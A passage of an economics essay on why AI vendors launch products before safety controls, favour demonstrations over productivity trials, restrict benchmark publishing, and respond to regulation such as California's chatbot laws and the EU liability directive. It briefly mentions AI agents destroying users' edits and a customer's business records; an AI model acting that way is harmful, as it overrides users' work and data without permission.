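Competition changes the example in two ways. First, some of the vendor's revenue may come at a rival's expense. If $6m of the $10m would otherwise have gone to a rival, society gains only $4m from the vendor's earnings. Adding the $8m benefit to users still leaves the total $3m a month short of the $15m of harm. Second, the vendor may have more to lose by waiting. If a month's delay would let a rival take $20m of business, the vendor would release early even if it had to pay for all $15m of the harm.

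A vendor can also launch for some users and not others. Suppose teenagers account for 5% of its revenue and half of the harm. Excluding them for a month would cost the vendor $500,000 and prevent $7.5m of harm, so it would be worthwhile even if the vendor bore only 7% of that harm. Meta and Character.AI used this option only years after launch.

### Does competition make AI developers release early?

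*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, gives the usual argument for blaming competition. If one company cuts back its safety tests to release sooner, its rivals have to do the same or fall behind. All of them end up testing less than they would like, and none gains a lasting lead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race of this kind, though the danger is a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, not a missing product control. Each of three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. In the main example, the labs complete the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

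Most of the labs' incentive to race that fast has to come from the prize for arriving first, like the $20m in the example above, because ignoring two thirds of the danger isn't enough to explain it. Gan also finds that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than all of them slowing down together, because its rivals slow only part of the way. But Gan chose the strength of the competition to match an assumed racing speed, so these numbers illustrate the argument but don't measure how strongly real labs compete.

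*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a racing game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying.

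The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, although this result depended on which other factors the researchers included. The game leaves out customers, courts and reputations, all of which could restrain a real company.

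Competition can also encourage safety. Trout expects AI companies to work hard on faults that are common and obvious to customers, such as made-up facts, because a company that fixes them will win business. Preventing a rare disaster brings no such advantage. A start-up that is losing money may worry more about falling behind its competitors than about an unlikely lawsuit. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes, so this conclusion suits his employer.

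AI companies' behaviour fits only part of Trout's prediction. Anyone could see that long chats made Bing hostile, and Microsoft quickly limited them. But several companies also added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Despite competition, they spent money or lost revenue to prevent disasters that had not happened.

Studies of ordinary software disagree about whether competition speeds up repairs. But Arora, Forman and colleagues estimated in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005) that competition led vendors to fix security flaws 52 days sooner on average, and the later version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), also found that competition sped up repairs. In the 2005 version, vendors with larger sales were also faster, as expected if a fix costs the same however many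 customers receive it.

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found nearly the opposite for web browsers. Jo examined 586 flaws from 2007 to 2016. Browser makers fixed them faster when a few companies held most of the market, although a very dominant company was slower. Jo argues that a company with many rivals gains fewer users from improving its security.

In Jo's model, each company's level of security is proportional to √((1 − B)(n − 1)) / n, where *n* is the number of companies and *B* is the share of users who will stay with their browser whatever happens. Going from two companies to five reduces each one's security by 20%. With two companies, security is 29% lower if half the users are loyal than if none are. A monopolist doesn't invest in security, because its users have no other browser to switch to.

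All three studies measured how quickly vendors repaired known flaws, not whether they released products too soon. Competition could make a company rush its launch and then hurry to repair the product, as in the 2003 model. Microsoft may have done this with Bing's chatbot, which it opened to users ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and restricted within days. But it had begun testing the underlying model before ChatGPT existed, so the timing alone doesn't prove it rushed.

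### Are AI users really locked in?

Early release is most valuable if customers stay, and AI users seem freer to leave than Windows users were in the 1990s. They can ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini the same question in plain English without buying new programs or converting files. A chatbot also doesn't become much more useful to one person because a neighbour uses it. Microsoft could copy Windows for almost nothing, but AI vendors must pay for the computing power each extra user needs, which is why they cap messages.

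Anderson cites a result from network economics that a vendor's customer base should be worth the total cost of its customers switching. A million customers who would each lose $100 by switching are worth $100m, but only $5m if they would each lose $5. On this reasoning, vendors of ordinary chatbots gain less from an early lead than Microsoft did, and risk losing more customers if a competitor offers better controls. But customers would switch for better controls only if they cared about them, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may never look for them.

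Lock-in explains only some of the differences in controls between AI products. A company that has connected an agent to its databases and trained its staff to use it can't replace it quickly, and a teenager who has spent months talking to a character on Character.AI may not want a substitute from another company. If lock-in were the main cause of late controls, these products should have worse controls than ordinary chatbots. Agents for businesses did disclose less about their safety than chat agents in the 2025 index. But ChatGPT Enterprise launched with a console for administrators, while ChatGPT, which seems easy to leave, went almost 34 months without parental controls.

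OpenAI's Sora app is an even clearer exception. People use a social video app partly because others do, so by Anderson's argument OpenAI had a strong reason to release it first and add controls later. But OpenAI launched it with several controls, including parental controls that it could probably adapt from ChatGPT with little work. The work a control takes may matter as much as the benefits of getting ahead.

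### Can a vendor repair a trained model as cheaply as ordinary code?

A vendor can plan to fix a product later only if it will be able to fix it. *Incentivizing Deep Fixes*, a paper on how to reward better software repairs, distinguishes deep fixes, which remove a fault's underlying cause, from shallow ones, which hide its symptoms. After a shallow fix, related faults may soon appear.

In ordinary code, a programmer can often find the faulty lines and change them. A trained model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. To change that behaviour, the developer usually has to train the model further and then check that it hasn't become worse at something else. OpenAI did this to stop its Codex models from destroying users' edits.

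Shallow fixes are much faster than repairing the underlying fault. Microsoft shortened Bing's chats within days, but ChatGPT still had a similar weakness in long conversations two and a half years later. A vendor that expected to repair such a fault soon after launch would have been too optimistic.

Some protections for AI users also become more expensive as the number of users grows, unlike the software fixes in the model by Arora, Caulkins and Telang. A parental setting costs about the same to build for a thousand families as for a million, but a filter uses computing power for every message it checks, and each human reviewer can handle only so many cases. Suppose one user in 100,000 triggers a self-harm alert each week and each review takes half an hour. With 100 million users, reviews would take 500 hours a week, or about 13 full-time staff. With a billion users, the company would need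 125 staff.

Some faults can't be fixed later. An update can't undo a death, and the developer of an open model can publish a safer version but can't make people who have already downloaded the old one use it.

These differences may help explain the order in which vendors add protections. A developer has good reason to train its model to refuse dangerous requests before launch, because changing the model later is slow. It can more easily postpone a settings menu, which is mostly ordinary code. Most of the AI products described earlier launched with trained refusals or filters and got parental controls later. But if a menu is easy to add at any time, something else must explain a delay of years.

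### Delays without a bad incentive

Vendors may release a product without a control because they don't yet know that users will need it. A related defence of early release is that developers learn about safety from real use. In *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, August and Niculescu (2013) explain that testers often can't reproduce the errors users find, because they depend on the particular combination of programs and files on a user's computer. Microsoft said in 2002 that automatic error reports from users had helped it address 29% of errors involving Windows XP and the programs running on it.

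In August and Niculescu's model, users find bugs faster as more people adopt the product, which favours releasing it early. But each remaining bug also annoys more people and damages the company's reputation. They found that more error reporting by users sometimes makes it better to release later, for example when a company has poor development practices and would have to spend a lot on processing the reports.

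If a company delayed a control because it didn't know about a problem, we would expect it to act soon after finding out. Microsoft did so with Bing's long sessions, but Character.AI kept open-ended chat available to minors for more than a year after the first lawsuit.

Vendors can also say that customers hadn't asked for a control. This reasonably explains why ChatGPT Enterprise lacked credit limits before it had shared credits. It doesn't explain the missing features in Amazon's cloud or Replit, because customers had asked Amazon for monitoring and Replit for separate databases.

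The people who need protection may also be unlikely to ask for it. A teenager has little reason to request parental controls, and a woman whose photo someone edits with Grok may not use X at all. A company that builds only what its customers request will neglect such people without intending harm. In these cases, the lack of requests overlaps with the economic explanation, because vendors have the strongest reason to listen to people who pay them.

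The most ordinary explanation is a shortage of engineers. It fits Amazon's early cloud, which lacked basic features as well as controls, and Meta's wish not to build its parental controls twice. For a small start-up, adding a control may mean delaying a feature that customers need before they can use the product.

But a shortage can't explain why vendors left finished controls off by default, as with the Windows XP firewall and Zoom's passcodes. Companies can also move engineers when their priorities change, as Zoom did during the pandemic.

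A shortage of engineers forces some features to wait, but the company still decides which ones. In the 20 months between Snapchat's switch for parents and ChatGPT's parental controls, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Enterprise a new usage dashboard, shared credits and roles with different permissions. Parental controls may have needed engineers with other specialities, and they raise difficult questions about teenagers' privacy. Still, OpenAI had enough engineers to build several controls for businesses while parents had none.

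## Why have demonstrations counted for more than measured productivity?

AI vendors have had limited reason to publish controlled trials of their products. If a vendor publishes none, buyers can't tell whether it got a bad result or never ran a trial, and under most contracts they pay the same whether or not the work is useful. Investors look mainly at growth and future models. These explanations are mostly inferred from who benefits, because vendors have said little about their motives. The evidence that software companies restrict measurement by others is firmer. Database companies have long barred customers from publishing performance tests, and at least two AI companies had similar bans in 2026.

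### Why silence should look suspicious

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that if sellers can cheaply prove how good their products are, buyers should assume the worst about any seller that doesn't. Their argument makes the shortage of trials puzzling.

Suppose three vendors have each run a trial of their own AI tool. The tools are worth $300, $200 and $100 a month per user. Buyers know these three values but not which tool has which value, and they can check any trial a vendor publishes. The table shows what buyers would pay.

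| | Best tool | Middle tool | Worst tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| The best vendor publishes | $300 | $150 | $150 |
| The middle vendor publishes too | $300 | $200 | $100 |

The best vendor publishes because it can then charge $300 instead of the average. That lowers the price of the other two tools to $150, so the middle vendor publishes as well. Buyers can then work out that the remaining vendor has the worst tool. Economists call this unravelling, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, by Dranove and Jin, reviews research on why it often doesn't happen.

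One reason is cost. If publishing a trial costs $60 per user, the best vendor still publishes one, but the middle vendor does not, because it would keep $140 by publishing and $150 by not publishing. Cost may explain why a small start-up has no trial, but it is a poor explanation for the largest companies. A trial of 800 programming tasks might cost $240,000 in pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, which is about that much every two minutes.

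Unravelling also fails when buyers don't know whether a seller has any evidence. Suppose there are six vendors and only three have run trials, which show that their tools are worth $300, $200 and $100. The other three vendors' tools are worth $200 on average. The first two vendors publish their results, and the third doesn't. Buyers can't distinguish the third vendor from the three that never ran a trial, so they pay the average value of those four tools, which is $175. The third vendor therefore gets $75 more than it would if buyers knew about its trial.

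This fits AI products well, because trials are so rare that a product without one arouses little suspicion. Real buyers may also be more trusting than the theory assumes. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, in which people disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise.

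Even a vendor with a good product may prefer not to publish test results if doing so would start a price war. Hotz and Xiao (2013), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that this can happen when better information makes customers more willing to switch. For example, if trials found two coding agents equally useful, many customers would buy the cheaper one.

### Do investors care about measured productivity?

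A demonstration can help a company raise money before it has results to measure. Cognition introduced its coding agent, Devin, in March 2024 with a video of it fixing a bug. The video had more than 30 million views by January 2026, according to Contrary Research. Within weeks of the launch, investors reportedly valued the company at $2 billion. In January 2025, the research lab Answer.AI reported that Devin had succeeded at three of the 20 tasks the lab gave it. The early investors were betting on later versions, and that bet may have been a good one, since Cognition now sells Devin to large companies.

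Investors judge an established company on more than demonstration videos, but not on its customers' productivity. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) scored Anthropic on the quality of its revenue, its use of capital, its governance, its independence in computing and its ability to hold off competitors. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reads Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a share offering as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Someone who buys shares on that basis is paying for future capability.

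According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. This broad duty doesn't oblige Anthropic to run trials. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, though a prospectus is meant to inform investors.

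Investors can measure benefit indirectly, by whether customers keep paying. PitchBook gave revenue quality the most weight and estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, meaning customers who spent $100 one year spent $140 the next. Few companies would increase their spending like that if they thought Claude was useless. But retention also rises when staff run pointless tasks to climb a token leaderboard. An early Anthropic investor seems to have had similar doubts, telling Axios that companies were beginning to realize how much they spent on Claude (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

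### Why vendors can earn as much from wasted work

Under seat or metered pricing, the vendor's revenue doesn't depend on what the customer produces. At $10 per million output tokens, an agent that writes 2 million tokens of code costs $20, whether the customer ships the code or deletes it. If the first attempt fails and the customer pays for another of the same length, the vendor earns $40 in total.

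Contracts also leave the risk of poor results with customers. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, compared the terms of six AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found no assurance of performance or accuracy in any. Such disclaimers are normal for software, so they aren't evidence that AI vendors lack confidence in their products.

Customers who get nothing from a product eventually cancel it, so vendors have a longer-term interest in results. Axios cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Sam Altman called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

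Vendors could also use better measurements for their own planning. Gardea (2026) argues in *AI Has a Measurement Problem* that AI companies can't separate lasting demand from use that is only for show. If 15% of a vendor's $10 billion in revenue came from such use, the vendor could lose $1.5 billion when customers started checking what they gained, after it had already bought computers to serve them. Token revenue may explain why vendors were slow to measure benefits, but a vendor planning several years ahead has good reason to measure them.

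### Why buyers didn't insist on evidence

Gardea, a software engineer at Instacart, thinks buyers mostly copied each other. Boards saw rival companies adopting AI and pressed managers to do the same, managers set spending targets, and employees met them. Salesforce, for example, set daily spending minimums for staff. Uber was paying $500 to $2,000 a month per engineer, while its chief operating officer said he couldn't connect the rising use of Claude Code to useful new features. Gardea's interpretation is based on a few technology companies.

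Copying can be sensible when ten competitors have each tested a tool and kept it, because their choices are useful evidence. But if nine of them bought it because the first one did, an eleventh company has only the first company's opinion to go on.

Companies may also struggle to get honest figures from their staff. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* points out that an employee who admits that a five-hour task now takes three risks being given more work, while executives who chose the tool need to justify its cost. Many companies had no good measure of productivity before AI either. The Decoder cites a Deloitte survey in which 60% of executives judged productivity by signs of activity, such as emails sent.

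Buyers' priorities had begun to change by mid-2026. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) says that six months earlier, every chief technology officer had worried that staff weren't using enough tokens, but that they now wanted to know what the tokens produced. Cognition was selling an answer to that question, but the surveys and budget overruns of the same period also suggest that priorities were changing.

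### Is a bad trial more costly than a good one is valuable?

A vendor whose demonstrations already impress buyers may have more to lose than to gain from a trial. Suppose buyers pay $250 a month for a tool, but the vendor privately thinks a trial is equally likely to show that it is worth $300, $200 or $100. Publishing the result would raise the price by $50 or lower it by $50 or $150, an average loss of $50. If buyers were paying only $150, the average would be a gain of $50. This incentive discourages trials only when buyers expect more from the product than the vendor does.

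This explanation also depends on vendors having to publish their results. A company that can keep a bad result private risks little by running a trial, apart from the cost. If companies did this, we would see mostly favourable trials, and most of the trials vendors have published are favourable. Anthropic's trial of AI and learning, in which programmers with an assistant scored lower on a quiz, is a clear exception. Nobody outside the companies can count the trials they kept private.

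### Do new models make trials pointless?

A demonstration can be ready on launch day, but by the time a trial's results appear, a newer version may have replaced the product it tested. That makes good results less useful for advertising and bad results easier to dismiss, so it doesn't clearly give vendors a reason to withhold results.

Vendors can avoid much of the problem by starting a trial before launch, since they have each model before the public does. Some findings also remain useful after a model is replaced. If a company learns that its staff can't review code as fast as an agent writes it, that finding may matter more with a better agent.

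### What the scores leave out

A 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom helps explain why companies work so hard on benchmarks. In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. For example, a teacher paid by test scores will spend more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity.

Take one task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best reward for each extra unit of effort on the measured task is:

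*reward = B₁ − k × B₂*

*B₁* is what a unit of effort on the measured task is worth to the employer, and *B₂* is what a unit on the unmeasured task is worth. *k* is how much effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If *B₁* is $10, *B₂* is $8 and *k* is 0.75, the best reward for a unit of measured effort is $4, even though that effort is worth $10. If *B₂* were $14, the formula would give a negative number, and the employer would do better to pay a fixed wage.

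For an AI developer, the measured task might be raising a benchmark score, and the unmeasured task might be making an agent's mistakes easy for customers to notice. Customers, investors and journalists can all see the score. None of them can reduce the total reward alone, so together they act like an employer that pays the full $10. The Decoder says that AI companies quickly target new benchmarks with focused training, which is what the model predicts.

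Whether customers suffer depends on *k*. Training a model on difficult mathematics may also make it better at accounting, in which case *k* is negative and raising the score helps everyone. Training it on the quirks of one test uses time and computing power that could have gone elsewhere. Developers probably do some of both. A company could avoid the problem by using productivity itself as the score, but a good productivity trial takes months, while a benchmark can run overnight.

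### Contracts that forbid publishing results

In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues tested several databases and published the results, which showed that Oracle's was very slow. DeWitt told Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, had called the head of the department and said, "You have to fire this guy", but the university refused.

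Oracle then barred people from publishing benchmarks of its databases. Most other database vendors adopted similar bans, known as DeWitt clauses, according to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for database benchmarking* (2021). Researchers got around them by leaving products unnamed, which made the results much less useful to buyers. IBM still had no such clause in 2002. The story of Ellison's anger comes from DeWitt's recollection twenty years later, but it is unusually direct evidence of a vendor trying to punish an unwelcome measurement.

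Vendors can fairly object that many benchmarks are bad. Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* accepts this, yet announces that the database company PlanetScale is dropping its ban on publishing benchmark results. Customers may now publish results if they test fairly and disclose everything needed to repeat the test. Anyone who publishes must let PlanetScale test their products in return. These conditions address careless and dishonest tests without giving the vendor a veto.

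Databricks dropped its ban in November 2021, days after announcing a record on a standard database test. This fits Grossman and Milgrom's argument that a company with a good result will want people to see it.

Some AI companies have DeWitt clauses too. Under Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), customers may not "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information" about its services. Luma AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which covers a video generator, has nearly identical wording. Two companies with such different products probably took the clause from a common template, so it doesn't prove that either had a bad result to hide, but it still prevents customers from publishing what they learn.

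Cursor's *Terms of Service* are closer to PlanetScale's, because they let customers share benchmark results if they include what others need to replicate them. The largest AI companies seem to be more permissive. Neither the restrictions in OpenAI's 2025 services agreement nor the main terms of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* ban publishing benchmarks. Anthropic does ban customers from using its services to build competing products. It also expects them to consider in good faith any request for a public quote from one of their executives about why they use Claude, so its standard contract helps it gather testimonials.

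Restrictions on safety testing are more common. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, leading companies' terms forbid researchers from trying to bypass a model's safeguards, even to test whether those safeguards work. This makes independent safety testing harder, but it wouldn't stop a customer from measuring how long its staff take to write a report.

### What vendors have said about measuring productivity

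Vendors mostly say publicly that productivity is hard to measure. Cognition called estimating the dollar value of engineering work "still an unsolved problem in our field". Anthropic reported in 2026 that it was producing eight times as many lines of code per day as before 2025, but conceded that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" (quoted by Gardea). That concession suggests Anthropic was not only trying to impress buyers.

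None of these statements shows an executive avoiding a trial for fear of the result. Court filings revealed what Meta employees had argued in private about parental controls. Without similar evidence about productivity trials, we can show that vendors had incentives to prefer demonstrations, but not how much those incentives affected their decisions. The simplest explanation, which may account for a good deal, is that until recently many buyers mainly wanted to know whether AI could do a task at all, and a demonstration can show that.

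### Does charging for results change the incentive?

If a vendor's income depended on useful work, it would have to measure that work. Cognition has partly tied its income to the value of Devin's work. In *AI should earn its keep*, Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2026), announced that if Devin delivers less engineering value than a customer pays for, the company will make up the difference with up to $10 million of credits. The offer is open only to companies that use Devin on a large scale and meet certain conditions (Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee*).

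An AI system reviews every completed task. It decides whether the work was useful, which for code usually means the customer accepted at least one of the proposed changes. It then estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed. Cognition converts the hours to dollars at a standard rate and, near the end of the annual contract, compares the total with the customer's spending. At $100 an hour, 8,000 hours of useful work would be worth $800,000, so a customer who had used $1 million of Devin would get $200,000 in credits.

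To check the system, Cognition asked 126 users how long 258 tasks would have taken them without Devin. It used 25 of the tasks to develop the system and the other 233 to test it. About half of the system's estimates were within a factor of two of the users' answers. Large errors on single tasks can cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias would not.

Such a bias is possible because the users were guessing, and METR's first trial showed how badly programmers can misjudge the time AI saves them. Some users also knew they were talking to Cognition. But the method has a safety margin because the users' estimates totaled 1.4 times the system's. If that ratio holds for other customers, users would have to overstate the hours by more than 40% before the system's estimates were too high.

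The calculation leaves out other costs. Cognition acknowledges that it doesn't count bugs that appear after the customer accepts the code. The published method also doesn't deduct the time staff spend reviewing Devin's work. A customer could therefore lose money and still get no credits. The credits are also worth less than cash, because a disappointed customer can spend them only on more Devin.

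The guarantee changes Cognition's incentive mainly for customers near or below break-even. If a customer spends $1 million and the system values the work at $3 million, Cognition still earns as much from another failed task as from a successful one.

The guarantee also does little to inform other buyers. Wu wrote that every AI vendor should be able to tell customers what they are getting for their money. Four days later, Cognition updated its customer agreement and kept the ban on publishing performance information that was already in its January *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026). Unless they negotiate an exception, customers can learn how much Devin helped them but can't publish it.

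Charging for each successful task would affect every sale. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects AI pricing to move this way. Intercom introduced a 99-cent charge for each customer-service question its AI agent resolves. This gives Intercom a reason to improve the agent, but also to define "resolved" generously. It counts a question as resolved if the person confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, so someone who gives up in frustration can count as a success.

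## Does outside pressure make controls arrive sooner?

If vendors postpone controls because other people bear the harm, they should act sooner once they start losing money or customers over it. Makers of ordinary software were more than twice as likely to fix a security flaw on any given day once the public knew about it. There is less evidence for AI, but in one fairly clear case in 2023, OpenAI added an age check to ChatGPT in Italy within a month of a regulator's order. It is too early to judge the new European liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026, or California's stricter rules for chatbots, most of which begin in July 2027.

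### Who paid for cash-machine fraud

Anderson began his 2001 paper by comparing cash machine fraud in different countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless, until fraud grew too common to ignore. US banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

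In the earlier worked example, a vendor's decision depended on its share of the harm. US banks bore most of the cost of fraud, so they had reason to buy whatever prevented the most fraud per dollar. A bank that could blame its customers had less reason to check whether its security worked.

The comparison covers only four countries, whose banks differed in other ways. Banks that rejected most complaints may also have recorded some real fraud as customers' mistakes, which would make the true difference larger than the reported one.

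### What happens when a flaw becomes public

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on the vendor, because customers learn that they are at risk and attackers learn where to look. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) measured the effect using records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT/CC, an American centre that told vendors about flaws privately and normally published them 45 days later. The paper estimated how likely a vendor was to release a fix on each day a flaw remained open, before and after the public knew about it.

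Disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix on any given day. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance each day of releasing a fix for a secret flaw and a 2.5% chance for a public one, half of all secret flaws would have a fix after about 69 days, compared with about 27 days for public ones.

People did not choose at random which flaws to publish. If they tended to publish flaws that attackers were already using, vendors might have hurried to fix them even without publication. But a second set of data gave consistent results.

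When several vendors share a flaw, the first to release a fix reveals the problem in everyone else's products. Arora and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the threat of this disclosure alone led vendors to release fixes about 24 days sooner. Competition for customers is a less reliable source of pressure, since studies of its effect disagree.

Legal pressure also seems to help. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors reacted faster under pressure from legislation. Vendors were also quicker to fix flaws that let attackers steal or alter data than flaws that only made a system unavailable. Privacy laws may partly explain this difference, but vendors may simply have considered theft more serious.

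*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) measured harm rather than repairs. It compared identity theft in US states before and after each state began requiring companies to tell people when their data had been stolen. The laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6% on average. Some of that reduction may have come from people protecting themselves after a warning rather than from better security.

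These studies apply to some AI failures better than others. Publicity exposed the hostile replies of Bing's chatbot, but ChatGPT's lack of parental controls was already public knowledge, and the Raines' lawsuit drew attention to the harm that could result. In both cases the vendor acted within weeks.

### Italy's order to OpenAI

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April. By then it had added an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

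The regulator listed its demands, and OpenAI met several of them to get back into the market, which is unusually good evidence that the regulator caused a change. OpenAI built an age check in four weeks, after running ChatGPT for four months without one.

The order made a control arrive sooner, but the control was weak. Users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's permission, and a child could do so falsely.

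### The rules and inquiries of late 2026

| Source of pressure | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on products so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's first chatbot law | A suicide-prevention protocol; break reminders for minors | In force since January 2026 | Large vendors already had some of these features |
| Adam's Law, California | Risk assessment before release, parental controls, time limits, audits | Most duties begin in July 2027 | OpenAI has some of the features but does not credit the law |
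| EU product liability directive | Compensation for harm from defects; no particular control | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | None known |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Documents and testimony; no particular control | Under way | None known |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing by law; the companies agreed to give access | Announced in October and November 2026 | None known |

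### California's two chatbot laws

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may include general-purpose ones. Companies must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) also requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

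SB 243 probably changed little at the largest companies. OpenAI had introduced break reminders in August 2025, two months before the governor signed the law, and released parental controls in September. Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for minors about two weeks after the signing, but the law didn't require that. The threat of stricter laws may have influenced both companies, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the lawsuits they faced at the same time.

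The second law, SB 1119, comes closer to banning the release of chatbots before their controls. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. From July 2027, companies that admit children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce those risks, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*.

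SB 1119 also addresses the main weakness of ChatGPT's parental controls, which work only if a teenager agrees to link accounts. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a child's sessions end after an hour by default, and total use stops at two hours a day. Push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations are off, with some flexibility for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings, so a teenager who refuses to link an account keeps the strictest version.

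To apply these defaults, companies must either determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. Eichen and Leong report that California's draft rules on age checks reject self-declaration, the method OpenAI used in Italy.

It is unclear whether Adam's Law changed any product before taking effect. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens shortly before the legislature passed the bill. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) describes automatic protections for users the company believes to be under 18, but does not attribute them to the bill. OpenAI may have expected such rules and prepared for them. A clearer test will come in July 2027, when OpenAI will have to switch off memory for 14-year-olds if ChatGPT still gives it to them by default. This test is clearer because O'Leary presents memory as useful for teenagers' safety and learning.

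Before OpenAI supported the bill, its lobbyists had fought a similar one in the previous session, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Days before SB 1119 passed, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Gizmodo reports that it was unclear what part, if any, Sam Altman played in the changes.

Under the final text, a child who suffers actual harm can sue over missing protections, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. Claims for financial harm must exceed $1,000, and claims for emotional harm must involve serious distress. SB 243, by contrast, let anyone injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 per violation. Families still have to prove their case, as British bank customers did. But a company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years once it has warned a parent of an imminent risk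 or knows that a child has been seriously harmed through its chatbot. Those records should make a family's case easier to prove.

### Europe's new liability rules

The EU has had rules on compensation for defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The update, Directive 2024/2853, covers software, including AI, and makes companies liable for harm from a defect even if they were not careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026.

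Its rules on evidence resemble the American banks' burden of proof. If a company doesn't disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. These rules matter for AI because only the developer can see how it trained and tested a model.

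The directive makes it risky to omit parental controls or spend caps if someone gets hurt, but it does not require them. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A firm that lost business records, as Jason Lemkin briefly seemed to have done, would probably have to rely on its contract. The directive would not help customers whose agents overspend either.

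The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to sue companies for careless conduct, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents with AI agents. Lawmakers were divided in October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member of the European Parliament argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

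Another European law, the AI Act, deals more directly with disclosure. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing it, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026)). Under those rules, people must generally be able to tell that they are talking to an AI system. This would not help a teenager who had become attached to a system they already knew was AI.

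### The Federal Trade Commission and advertising claims

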